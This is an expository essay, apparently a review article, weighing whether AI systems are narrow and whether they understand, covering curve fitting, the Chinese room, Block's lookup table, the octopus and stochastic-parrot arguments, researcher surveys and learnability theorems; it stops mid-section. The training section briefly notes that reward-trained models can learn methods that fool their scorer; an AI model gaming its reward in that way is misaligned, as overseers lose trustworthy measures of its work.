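# Are AI systems narrow, and do they understand what they do?

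## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of research that dates from the 1950s. The term is also commonly used for the programs the field has produced, such as those that play chess, match faces, translate, predict the shapes of proteins and hold conversations. Critics often argue that people overrate these programs. They say the programs are data-driven algorithms that each solve a niche task, detecting patterns in data and extending them without understanding what the data are about. They conclude that people should trust the programs only within limits and have little to fear from them.

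The strongest version of the argument starts with how a program gets its skill. A program that learned from examples is reliable where new cases resemble those examples. Further away, nothing ties its answers to the truth, and it lacks the understanding of the subject it would need to recognize a wildly wrong answer, so its errors come without warning. A program that grasps nothing beyond its task also cannot form plans for the wider world. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, recall that until quite recently AI researchers generally agreed that these systems lack understanding. Face-recognition software does not know that faces are parts of bodies, and self-driving systems miss the eye contact that drivers and pedestrians use to avoid accidents. Unpredictable errors were the telltale sign of this lack. According to Stanford University's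 *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), even the most advanced models still have many failure modes that nobody can predict or easily fix.

The claim combines two statements about AI systems, that they are narrow and that they lack understanding, with a conclusion about trust and fear. One of these can be true while another is false. A pocket calculator is narrow and understands nothing, yet people rightly trust its sums. A program with enough patterns to draw on might handle hundreds of kinds of task without understanding any of them, and a program for a single task might contain a complete and correct model of it. There can also be reason to distrust a system without reason to fear it. Failure without warning is a reason for distrust, and it is a reason for fear as well if the system steers a lorry.

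### How a program learns from examples

A data-driven algorithm is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A training procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples.

A straight line, y = ax + b, is about the smallest model that can be trained on examples, with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Suppose the examples are the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and both numbers start at zero. The line then predicts 0 every time and misses by 1, 4 and 9. The usual measure of total error is the sum of the squared misses, here 1 + 16 + 81 = 98. Calculus gives the direction to nudge each number to reduce the total. One small step moves a to 0.72 and b to 0.28, and the total drops to about 48. Many more steps lead to y = 4x − 10/3, the least-squares line, whose total error of 2/3 is the lowest any straight line can reach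 on these points.

The examples came from the rule "square the number", which the line does not contain:

| x | The line's answer | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 8.67 | 9 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 100 |

Between 1 and 3, the line is off by at most 0.67, which is good enough for many purposes, but at 10 it is off by more than 63. A program that had found the squaring rule would also be right at 10. Extrapolation means applying a fitted pattern beyond the range of the examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on.

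A closer fit would not settle whether a program has the rule. The curve y = x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through all three points exactly, as the squaring rule does, but at x = 10 it gives 604 instead of 100. A program could score perfectly on the examples using either one, so telling them apart requires testing the program at another value of x.

### Language models, reward and agents

Modern systems replace the line with a neural network, a program made of many simple units that each add up inputs, multiplied by adjustable numbers called weights, and pass on a result. A large language model is a neural network with billions to trillions of weights, by Mitchell and Krakauer's count, and developers train it first to predict text. The procedure gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly, much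 as it adjusted a and b. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the result as a statistical model of how words and phrases go together. That description comes close to the critics' premise about patterns, and much of the dispute is over whether it leaves anything out.

Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. AAAI (2025), the report of a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened, mentions feedback from thousands of people as part of the standard effort to make models more factual.

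In text prediction, the target is always something a person wrote. A model trained by reward has no text to match, so it can learn methods that were never in the text it read, provided it tries them and they score well. It can also learn methods that merely fool the scorer. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Mitchell and Krakauer mention it as a system that seems to bring an "alien" kind of intuition to the game. A model that has learned by reward is still a data-driven algorithm, but "it extends the patterns in its data" describes it less well, because part of that data is a record of its own successes and failures.

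An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It receives a goal, picks an action such as a web search or a piece of code to execute, gets the result, and picks another action until the task is finished. Calling a system an agent does not imply that it has purposes of its own.

### Narrow, general and in between

A narrow AI performs one kind of task and cannot transfer its skill to others. A general AI can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though authors set the threshold in different places. Many systems could fall between the two, able to do several kinds of task but far fewer than a human can. People on both sides of the debate forget this when they treat a system's limits as proof that it is narrow, or its range of tasks as proof that it is general.

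Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the term "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. It covers protein-structure prediction, chess, transcription, film recommendations, face matching and text generators. In Bender's view, these are separate systems, "all purpose-built", and lumping them together creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Bender also distinguishes three things that researchers mean by "generalization". The first is that a system works on new data of the kind it trained on. The second is that one type of algorithm suits many tasks, although each resulting system stays specialised. The third is the hope for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do, an ambition that Bender blames for a good deal of bad science.

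Bender seems right about the label. A protein predictor's success is not evidence about a chatbot, and nobody can test a claim that "AI cannot" do something until it names a system. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, also find that current definitions lack cohesion, and they attribute this more to different philosophical starting points than to disagreement over evidence.

"Purpose-built" is harder to accept for large language models. One trained network, with the same weights, translates, summarises, writes code and answers questions about tax law, jobs that used to take separate programs. It doesn't fit any of Bender's three meanings well, because it is more than a recipe that someone could retrain but learns less flexibly than a person. How narrow a system looks depends partly on how one counts tasks. A defender of narrowness can argue that such a model does only one thing, produce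 plausible text, but by that count a human translator and a human tax adviser who work by email also do only one thing. Anyone measuring breadth therefore has to state how they count tasks.

### Three senses of "understand"

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer review the arguments on both sides without defining understanding. But they close with three questions that correspond roughly to three senses of the word. People who disagree about whether machines understand are often using different senses.

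Understanding a concept or rule, in the performance sense, means using it correctly across varied and new cases. The evidence is behaviour, but it is hard to find cases that are really new. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model that scored near human level on a test where it had to pick the statement that fitted an argument (say, whether car theft is a felony, given an argument about felons' right to vote). Researchers noticed that single words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they rebalanced the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing. BERT had learned a shortcut, meaning a pattern that gives right answers on the training and test data but is not what the task is meant to test.

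In the stricter, internal-structure sense, a system understands a subject if it has internal states that represent how the parts of the subject are connected, and uses them to produce its answers. Mitchell and Krakauer hold that human understanding works this way, through compact causal models, and they cite the step from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's gravity. Behaviour is at best indirect evidence of this kind of understanding, since a big enough store of correlations might give the same outputs. To get direct evidence, researchers have to read the network's internal activity, change it, and see whether the answers change as the supposed model predicts.

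Another sense of understanding is the felt sense, which means grasping a meaning as a conscious subject does. A language model can use the word "tickle" but has never had the sensation. Mitchell and Krakauer ask a corresponding question, whether it is a category error to talk of understanding in such systems. Their question is somewhat wider, because it also concerns the link between words and physical things. There is no agreed test for understanding in the felt sense. Fluent conversation is poor evidence, since people readily credited understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. Introspection does not help much either. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, a commentary on interviews with five experts, Downes (2026) complains that the experts say machines attach meaning to words differently from people, and suspects that the experts do not know how people do it.

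The senses of "understand" differ in what they imply for the argument's conclusion. If a system fails in the performance sense, that is a direct reason to distrust it. If it lacks an internal model, that is a reason to doubt that it will do well on cases nobody has tried. But a lack of feeling doesn't predict any particular mistake, so a critic who shows only that has not yet shown anything about reliability. Mitchell still thinks the tools for testing performance and internal models are inadequate. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and proposes to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

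### Who holds the claim

Bender comes close to holding the whole claim. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports Bender's view that stories of AI ending humanity are far from current reality and that the immediate risks deserve more concern, so "little fear" here means little fear of extinction. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued separately against fearing AI. John Searle's Chinese room and the image of the "stochastic parrot" are famous ways of denying that AI understands. Mitchell and Krakauer quote a researcher who rejects the claim, having been convinced by Google's LaMDA chatbot that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts".

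*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, taken in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people with at least two recent publications in the field, about 5% of those eligible. (Mitchell and Krakauer give the sample for the main result as 480, but that is everyone who finished the questionnaire.) Respondents judged whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. For models that also learn from images or sensors, 67% agreed. The surveyors deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two respondents could agree completely about what the systems do and still answer differently. On the text-only question, agreement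 was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, and Americans were heavily overrepresented, so the nearly even split may partly reflect who replied.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about existing systems. It collected 303 complete responses, mostly from academics, through mailing lists and social media between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed, while 56% of students agreed. In a separate list of entities, fewer respondents picked such systems as intelligent than picked ants. Yet when respondents ticked which abilities the systems lack, just 36% ticked understanding, compared with 59% for reasoning and 54% for generalization. Højer and colleagues read the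 36% as a change since 2022, but this is doubtful. The earlier question was about what is possible in principle, and leaving an ability unticked is weak evidence that a respondent thinks the systems have it. For example, 47% didn't tick embodiment, though ChatGPT has no body.

The figure the press quotes most comes from the AAAI panel's survey of 475 respondents, two thirds of them in academia. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question to large language models and reported the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, so the 76% may describe a smaller group. Doubting that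 one method will produce general AI is also different from judging current systems to be narrow.

All these answers predate the systems of late 2026, and no respondent in any of the three surveys was asked about the whole argument. The 2022 poll has the most information about fear. About 36% of its respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. 23% both thought automation could plausibly transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and disagreed that general AI should be a priority for their field.

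## Arguments from how the systems are built

Some philosophers and linguists think that no test result could show that a program understands language, because of how the program works. It handles symbols by their shape, or it learns which words tend to follow which, and in their view neither can amount to grasping meaning, however good the answers become. Their opponents infer intelligence from the good answers and treat how the program works as secondary.

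### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burned one and storms out without paying. Although this isn't stated in the story, the program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, because it used a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and argued against it with a thought experiment.

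Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He does not know that the batches are a restaurant script, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Searle stipulates that the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but those are the only stories he understands. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

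The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Strong AI is therefore false.

Many critics accept the second step but deny that it settles the matter. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, so by a standard on which the room understands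 Chinese, his stomach would understand things too.

Memorising the rules helps Searle less than it seems to. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The philosopher David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, points out that the replies would express memories and opinions that come from the program and its data, not Searle's own. If anything there understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about it. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, similarly wrote in 1989 that Searle had not ruled out two separate minds in one body. The first step therefore misstates what a defender of strong AI has to believe. The defender can hold that running the program creates understanding without holding that whoever runs it gains that understanding. Roger Penrose, the mathematical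 physicist, finds it very implausible that an understanding could accompany a man's calculations without affecting his awareness. He may be right, but intuitions about a man who has memorised such a large rule book are weak evidence.

In the "robot reply", Searle's critics accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what words mean, and propose giving it a camera, arms and legs. Searle, who imagines himself doing the computer's work, answers that the camera would only send him more symbols, and that some of the symbols he hands out would move the robot's legs without his knowing it. He adds that his critics concede his main point when they add a connection with the world to the handling of symbols. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, agreed that handling symbols is not enough but rejected Searle's conclusion. He replied that a little man in the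 robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and things, and that this doesn't show every link is wrong.

Searle later generalised the argument. Programs work on the form of symbols (syntax), minds have contents that are about something (semantics), and syntax is not enough for semantics, so a program is not enough for a mind. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, answered with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. He argued that the text of a program is as inert as a recipe, but a running computer is a physical process with causes and effects. Searle's answer is that if the physics matters, the program isn't what produces the understanding. He agrees that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines, and he calls it an empirical question whether some other material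 could do what brains do.

That rejoinder, however, narrows Searle's conclusion to the claim that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, whatever the hardware. To show that a particular computer understands nothing, he also needs the premise that its hardware lacks the brain's relevant causal powers, and he says little about what those powers are or how to detect them.

### The lookup table

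In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) rejected a behavioural definition of intelligence, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. Block thought this definition was wrong even if "sensibly" could be defined without presupposing intelligence.

Block's counterexample is a machine that stores conversations. A conversation of limited length can go only a limited number of ways, so programmers could in principle list every sensible one. The machine finds the conversation so far on the list and types the next line. It could respond sensibly to any questioner for as long as the stored conversations last, but Block thinks the machine clearly isn't intelligent. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

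If a conversation runs to 200 words and only ten words would make sense at each point, the list would have to hold roughly 10²⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) weights can't store such a list. It may well have memorised many passages, but it has to compute most of its replies from something far more compact.

In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Maudlin argues that the size of the table doesn't matter. If an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour in principle, he says, it is an open question how large such a system has to be, and language models prove that it need not be bigger than the universe. He seems right that the size is an open question, but his point about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the matter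 in dispute.

Block allowed that intelligence could arise from processing unlike ours. He imagined Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds work on different engineering principles. Denying them intelligence, he wrote, would be "crude human chauvinism". His lookup-table argument therefore rules out one mechanism and leaves many others possible. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even this, arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. If Block is right, a critic of language models has to find out what mechanism they use, because the lookup-table argument doesn't establish that.

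### The octopus and the parrot

Searle and Block wrote about programs in general, but Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), wrote about language models. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks and sounds. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. A model that trains only on text has access to the forms but not the intentions. They argue that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it, so such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

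They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing of English or of life on land, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus sends back the kind of praise B used to send. But when a bear attacks and A begs for help making a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

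Searle grants that the room answers perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail when asked for help with a bear, so their argument can be tested. Current chatbots do give usable advice about fending off a bear with sticks. A defender can reply that chatbots were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. That is a fair point about the test, but it weakens the principle. If more text about bears yields better advice about bears, then the amount and variety of text matter, and the definition of "form" alone doesn't establish where the improvement has to stop.

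The argument also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning if its training data include more than form, for example pictures paired with descriptions. The leading models now train on images as well, and on rewards that depend on whether code runs, so their training is no longer limited to form. How well they connect text with images is a separate question. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, one reader relays a test by the statistician Gary Smith in which models drew a good possum but attached the requested labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for instance. Another reader, who works on computer vision, suspected an engineering problem, because developers used to train vision components separately and add them afterwards,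 and expected models to pass the test within one to three years.

Bender returned to the theme in 2021 with Timnit Gebru and other colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper covered other subjects, including the energy that training consumes, the biases in text from the web and how readily readers assume there is a mind behind fluent prose. The parrot comparison has since spread beyond the paper. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, states the objection in its usual current form, which is that the models merely recombine patterns without genuine understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems.

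That step in the argument is doubtful, because a mathematical proof also recombines known rules of inference, and it can settle a question that nobody had settled before. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein gave a more general reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), arguing that a training objective does not determine the mechanism that meets it. Suppose training rewards a model for correctly continuing the text "37 squared is". The model could earn the same reward by storing the answer or by learning to square numbers. With enough different numbers, learning to square them takes up less space in the model than storing every answer. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced eyes and memories.

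Goldstein and Levinstein's reply shows only that a model trained to predict text could have an internal grasp of its subject, not that it does. They then argue, from studies of models' internal activity, that language models do represent the world by the standards of several philosophical theories of representation. But they consider the evidence inconclusive for beliefs and desires, which require stable dispositions to act.

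In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi separates acting successfully from being intelligent. He argues that language models process text with extraordinary success, often indistinguishably from people, but have no intelligence or understanding. The distinction is useful, and it weakens part of the sceptical case about AI, because a system that acts in the world can do harm whether or not it is intelligent. But Floridi also supports his denial of intelligence with a list of failings: catastrophic breakdowns, made-up information, and occasional trouble with elementary logic and simple mathematics. The list describes the systems of 2023. Models still make things up, but the best of them now win gold medals in mathematical olympiads. If trouble with simple mathematics was evidence that models lack intelligence, overcoming it should count as some evidence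 that they have it. Floridi could drop the list and rely on the distinction alone, but his argument would then no longer indicate which tasks the systems will get wrong.

### How an internal state could mean something

All these denials depend on some view of what gives a symbol its meaning. Philosophers have proposed several, and on most of them the symbols in a computer could have meaning.

One family of theories holds that a state gets its meaning from its role within its system. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state stands for kiwis because it is connected in the right way to states for "bird" and "flightless", and the state for "flightless" is a negation applied to a state for flying. If this is correct, text alone could supply a good deal of meaning, since text is full of such connections. One objection is that the same connections might fit some other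 subject equally well, and nothing within the system would tie them to actual birds.

On a second kind of theory, an internal state gets its meaning from a causal link to something outside the system. Such theories face a puzzle about error. Suppose an alarm has a state that switches on when a dog approaches, and also when a fox approaches at dusk. If the state means whatever switches it on, it means "dog, or fox at dusk", and the alarm can never be wrong. A satisfactory theory has to explain how the state can mean just "dog", so that the alarm is wrong when a fox switches it on.

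The most common answer appeals to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection kept hearts for doing that, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating dogs if the system kept it because it indicated dogs. When a fox triggers that state, the state is malfunctioning. Fred Dretske, who developed a theory of this type, thought it ruled out most machines. In his view, an adding machine doesn't literally add, because people built it to serve their purposes and its states have no history of their own. He compared such states to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, however, that this view seems not to rule out artificial systems that acquire the right history by learning.

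*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that training can connect a language model's internal states to the world. These states are vectors, long lists of numbers that play the role of symbols. Training alters the network and keeps whatever improves its score. If a pattern of activity survives because it carried information about which city is the capital of France, for example, then carrying that information is its function, and it can be correct or mistaken. Mollo and Millière put most weight on the later stage of training, in which people's judgements supply the score. They also argue, against the robot reply, that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

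Their emphasis on the later stage is sensible. In text prediction, the score depends on matching what someone wrote, and people write many falsehoods, so a state that survives this stage might have the function of tracking what people say about France rather than what is true of it. Rewards for true answers or working code depend more directly on the facts, though human judges make mistakes too. Searle would reject this whole approach, because he held that nothing has meaning of its own unless it is at least potentially conscious. On that view, no history of selection could by itself give a system's states meaning.

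### From behaviour to general intelligence

The most prominent statement of the opposite inference appeared as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They define general intelligence in the usual way, by the range of human cognitive tasks a system can do. They require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual person meets those standards, or a human way of thinking, because they consider that requirement arbitrary.

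Chen and colleagues judge machines as people judge one another, by inferring understanding from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside the head. Johnson summarises their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, and researchers at the same university had found in March 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier is expert performance, including olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. Chen and colleagues hold that frontier models had reached the first two tiers, and that this is more evidence than anyone demands of a person.

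Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no world model by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. For example, if the Moon were twice as far away, its tidal pull would be about an eighth as strong, and a system that can work this out and answer many similar questions has a world model in their sense. This definition depends only on performance. Critics usually mean something stricter, an internal representation that the system uses to get its answers, and Block's table could answer questions about the Moon without such a representation. Ali Hasan, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that the reply conflicts with Searle's argument but does not address it.

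The "parrot" objection is easier to test because it implies that the models will fail on new problems. Olympiad organisers write new problems every year, so the medals in the middle tier already count against this prediction. A contributor to Leiter Reports with 35 years of work around machine learning defended it in February 2026. This contributor argued that models that learn correlations can interpolate between their examples but break down beyond them, and that there was no reason to expect original proofs from them. AI systems have since produced many original proofs. Another contributor, who has written with Millière, doubted that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is still useful. A model's inputs have so many dimensions that almost any new input falls outside the region its examples enclose, so almost everything it does with new material counts as extrapolation.

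Chen and colleagues answer several other objections with comparisons to people. They argue that intelligence does not require movement, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of correct answers to any question, would be intelligent without setting its own goals. A chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year, so slow learning does not rule out intelligence. Some of these comparisons are loose. Hawking, for example, had a body and pursued his own projects all his life. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, argues that Chen and colleagues treat bodies inconsistently. Their definition measures general intelligence by what humans can do, yet they call it human-centred bias when someone includes movement among those abilities.

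The short essay *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question has no single yes-or-no answer, because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and a system can have some of them and lack others. If so, the comment's evidence supports quite well the limited conclusion that by early 2026 the best models performed at expert level across an unusually wide range of intellectual tasks. Whether to call that general intelligence depends on which abilities one thinks a system can lack and still qualify.

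### What knowledge of the construction adds

Maudlin's main objection to the comment, also published in Daily Nous, is about evidence. When people infer that someone is intelligent, they use everything they know, including that the speaker is human and has no phone to consult. Maudlin compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery store. A glance is enough, but a shopper who learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations would be right to look more closely. Similarly, it isn't prejudice to ask for more evidence of intelligence from a system that a large team of engineers built to produce human-sounding text.

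This argument is correct but limited. Researchers were right to look more closely at BERT, whose near-human score rested on a shortcut. A model's training on most of the web is also a reason to discount its success on questions that the web answers. But the size of the discount depends on the question, and it is small for a problem that nobody had solved when training ended. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him that a very different kind of system was intelligent. He replied that output alone never could, because of the lookup table. This claim goes further than the one about fruit, because a shopper can check the fruit by cutting it open.

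Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, extends the asymmetry between humans and language models. Vannacci argues that because nobody fully knows how human minds produce behaviour, nobody has an explanation of it that competes with intelligence. Language models' behaviour does have a competing explanation, because they are known to work by statistically optimising the prediction of the next piece of text. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require showing behaviour that this mechanism cannot explain.

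But the known principle explains very little. It covers how training adjusts the weights and how the finished network does its arithmetic, but not why a particular network gets one proof right and another wrong. Vannacci concedes that the internal steps are hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's criterion also has the odd consequence that humans would lose their claim to intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the firing of neurons, since a sufficient mechanism would then be known. A complete account of the parts rules out understanding in the whole only if one assumes so from the start.

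In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Edward Feser (2026), a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, argues that the evidence doesn't matter. He first objects that the definition is circular, because it explains intelligence by "cognitive tasks", which are presumably tasks that take intelligence. The definition is also too broad, in his view, because an imitation of intelligence could satisfy it, just as imitation gold could satisfy "a yellow metal". Feser holds that intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He regards skill in mathematics and language as a normal result of these capacities, but not as intelligence itself.

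Feser then compares AI to stage magic. However astonishing a trick is, the audience knows it isn't real magic, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic. He argues that computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. But magic is defined partly by its method, and many other achievements are not. A calculator that gets sums right by ordinary electronics has really found the sums, even if Dretske would say that its owner did the adding. Feser therefore needs a reason to think that understanding is like magic in this respect. His reason is Searle's claim about syntax and semantics, which has the difficulties already described.

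### Which of these arguments predict mistakes

Searle's Chinese room assumes perfect answers from the start, so it cannot imply that a system without understanding will answer badly. It follows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if some systems used language as well as people in every context, and a thought experiment showed that they did not "really" understand, then real understanding would be undetectable and have no effects. It would be understanding only in the felt sense.

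Feser tries to connect his argument to behaviour. He writes that programs often get nuances wrong and so reveal that they don't grasp what they are saying, but he also holds that fixing such errors yields only "a more convincing simulation". He therefore treats errors as evidence that understanding is missing but doesn't treat their disappearance as evidence of understanding, so no record of performance, good or bad, could bear on his conclusion. Someone deciding whether to let a program read X-rays couldn't use his argument to estimate how many fractures it would miss.

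Other arguments from construction do make predictions, usually because they identify something specific that the training left out. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives an example from law. Judges often decide cases partly for reasons they don't write down, especially in appeal courts. Models learn from the written opinions, so they should decide cases more like law students than like judges, and Leiter reports that legal scholars have found this pattern. The explanation might be wrong, and training on other records of how courts behave might remove the effect, but researchers can test the prediction by giving models and judges the same cases.

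## Theorems about what can be learned from data

Several researchers have tried to make these arguments more rigorous with proofs. Some theorems set limits on what a system can learn from data. Others show that a sufficiently capable system must have learned a good deal about its surroundings. How far each theorem applies to real systems depends on whether its assumptions fit them.

### Meaning from text alone

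Bender and Koller, who used the octopus to argue that a model cannot learn meaning from form, discussed computer code as a possible exception. Programmers write tests such as "assert square(3) == 9", which stop the program if the two sides differ. They usually write assertions they expect to pass, so a model that reads many of them gets evidence about what "square" does without running anything. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether such evidence could ever be enough to learn meaning.

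The learner gets more help than any real text would give it. It can pick any two expressions and any surrounding code, and an oracle tells it whether the two have the same value there. From the answers it builds a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then uses only these representations to judge whether two expressions are equal in a given context. The learner has "emulated" the language if these judgements are always right, which is a strict version of understanding in the performance sense.

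The first theorem shows that the learner can succeed in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle confirms that one equals the expression, then uses that string's place in the order as the expression's representation. Since 2 + 6 and 5 + 3 lead to the same string, they get the same number.

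This method fails when programs contain variables. Suppose a program checks whether a number n is less than a hidden value M, which can be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent the check so that the second program can determine, for every n, whether the check equals "True". If M is infinite, the oracle returns yes for every n the learner tries, and the learner has to stop at some point. If the largest n it tried was 1,000, it would have received the same answers for M = 1,001, so it would build the same representation in both cases. But the right answers differ at n = 1,001, so no learner can succeed for every possible M.

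The proof is correct, but the obstacle has little to do with text. A learner or a person who could run these programs a finite number of times would be left with the same doubt. The proof also depends on allowing M to be infinite. If M had to be finite, the learner could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer changed. Merrill and colleagues point out that a limit on n makes the problem easy, since the learner can keep halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there.

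### Learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to have proved a much broader result, that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable (possible in principle but infeasible in practice). The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. Ingenia can draw examples of situations and what people did in them, and has to find a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way.

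The standard for "human-like" is low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. The program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

The program must choose a fitting behaviour somewhat more often than blind guessing would. The method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

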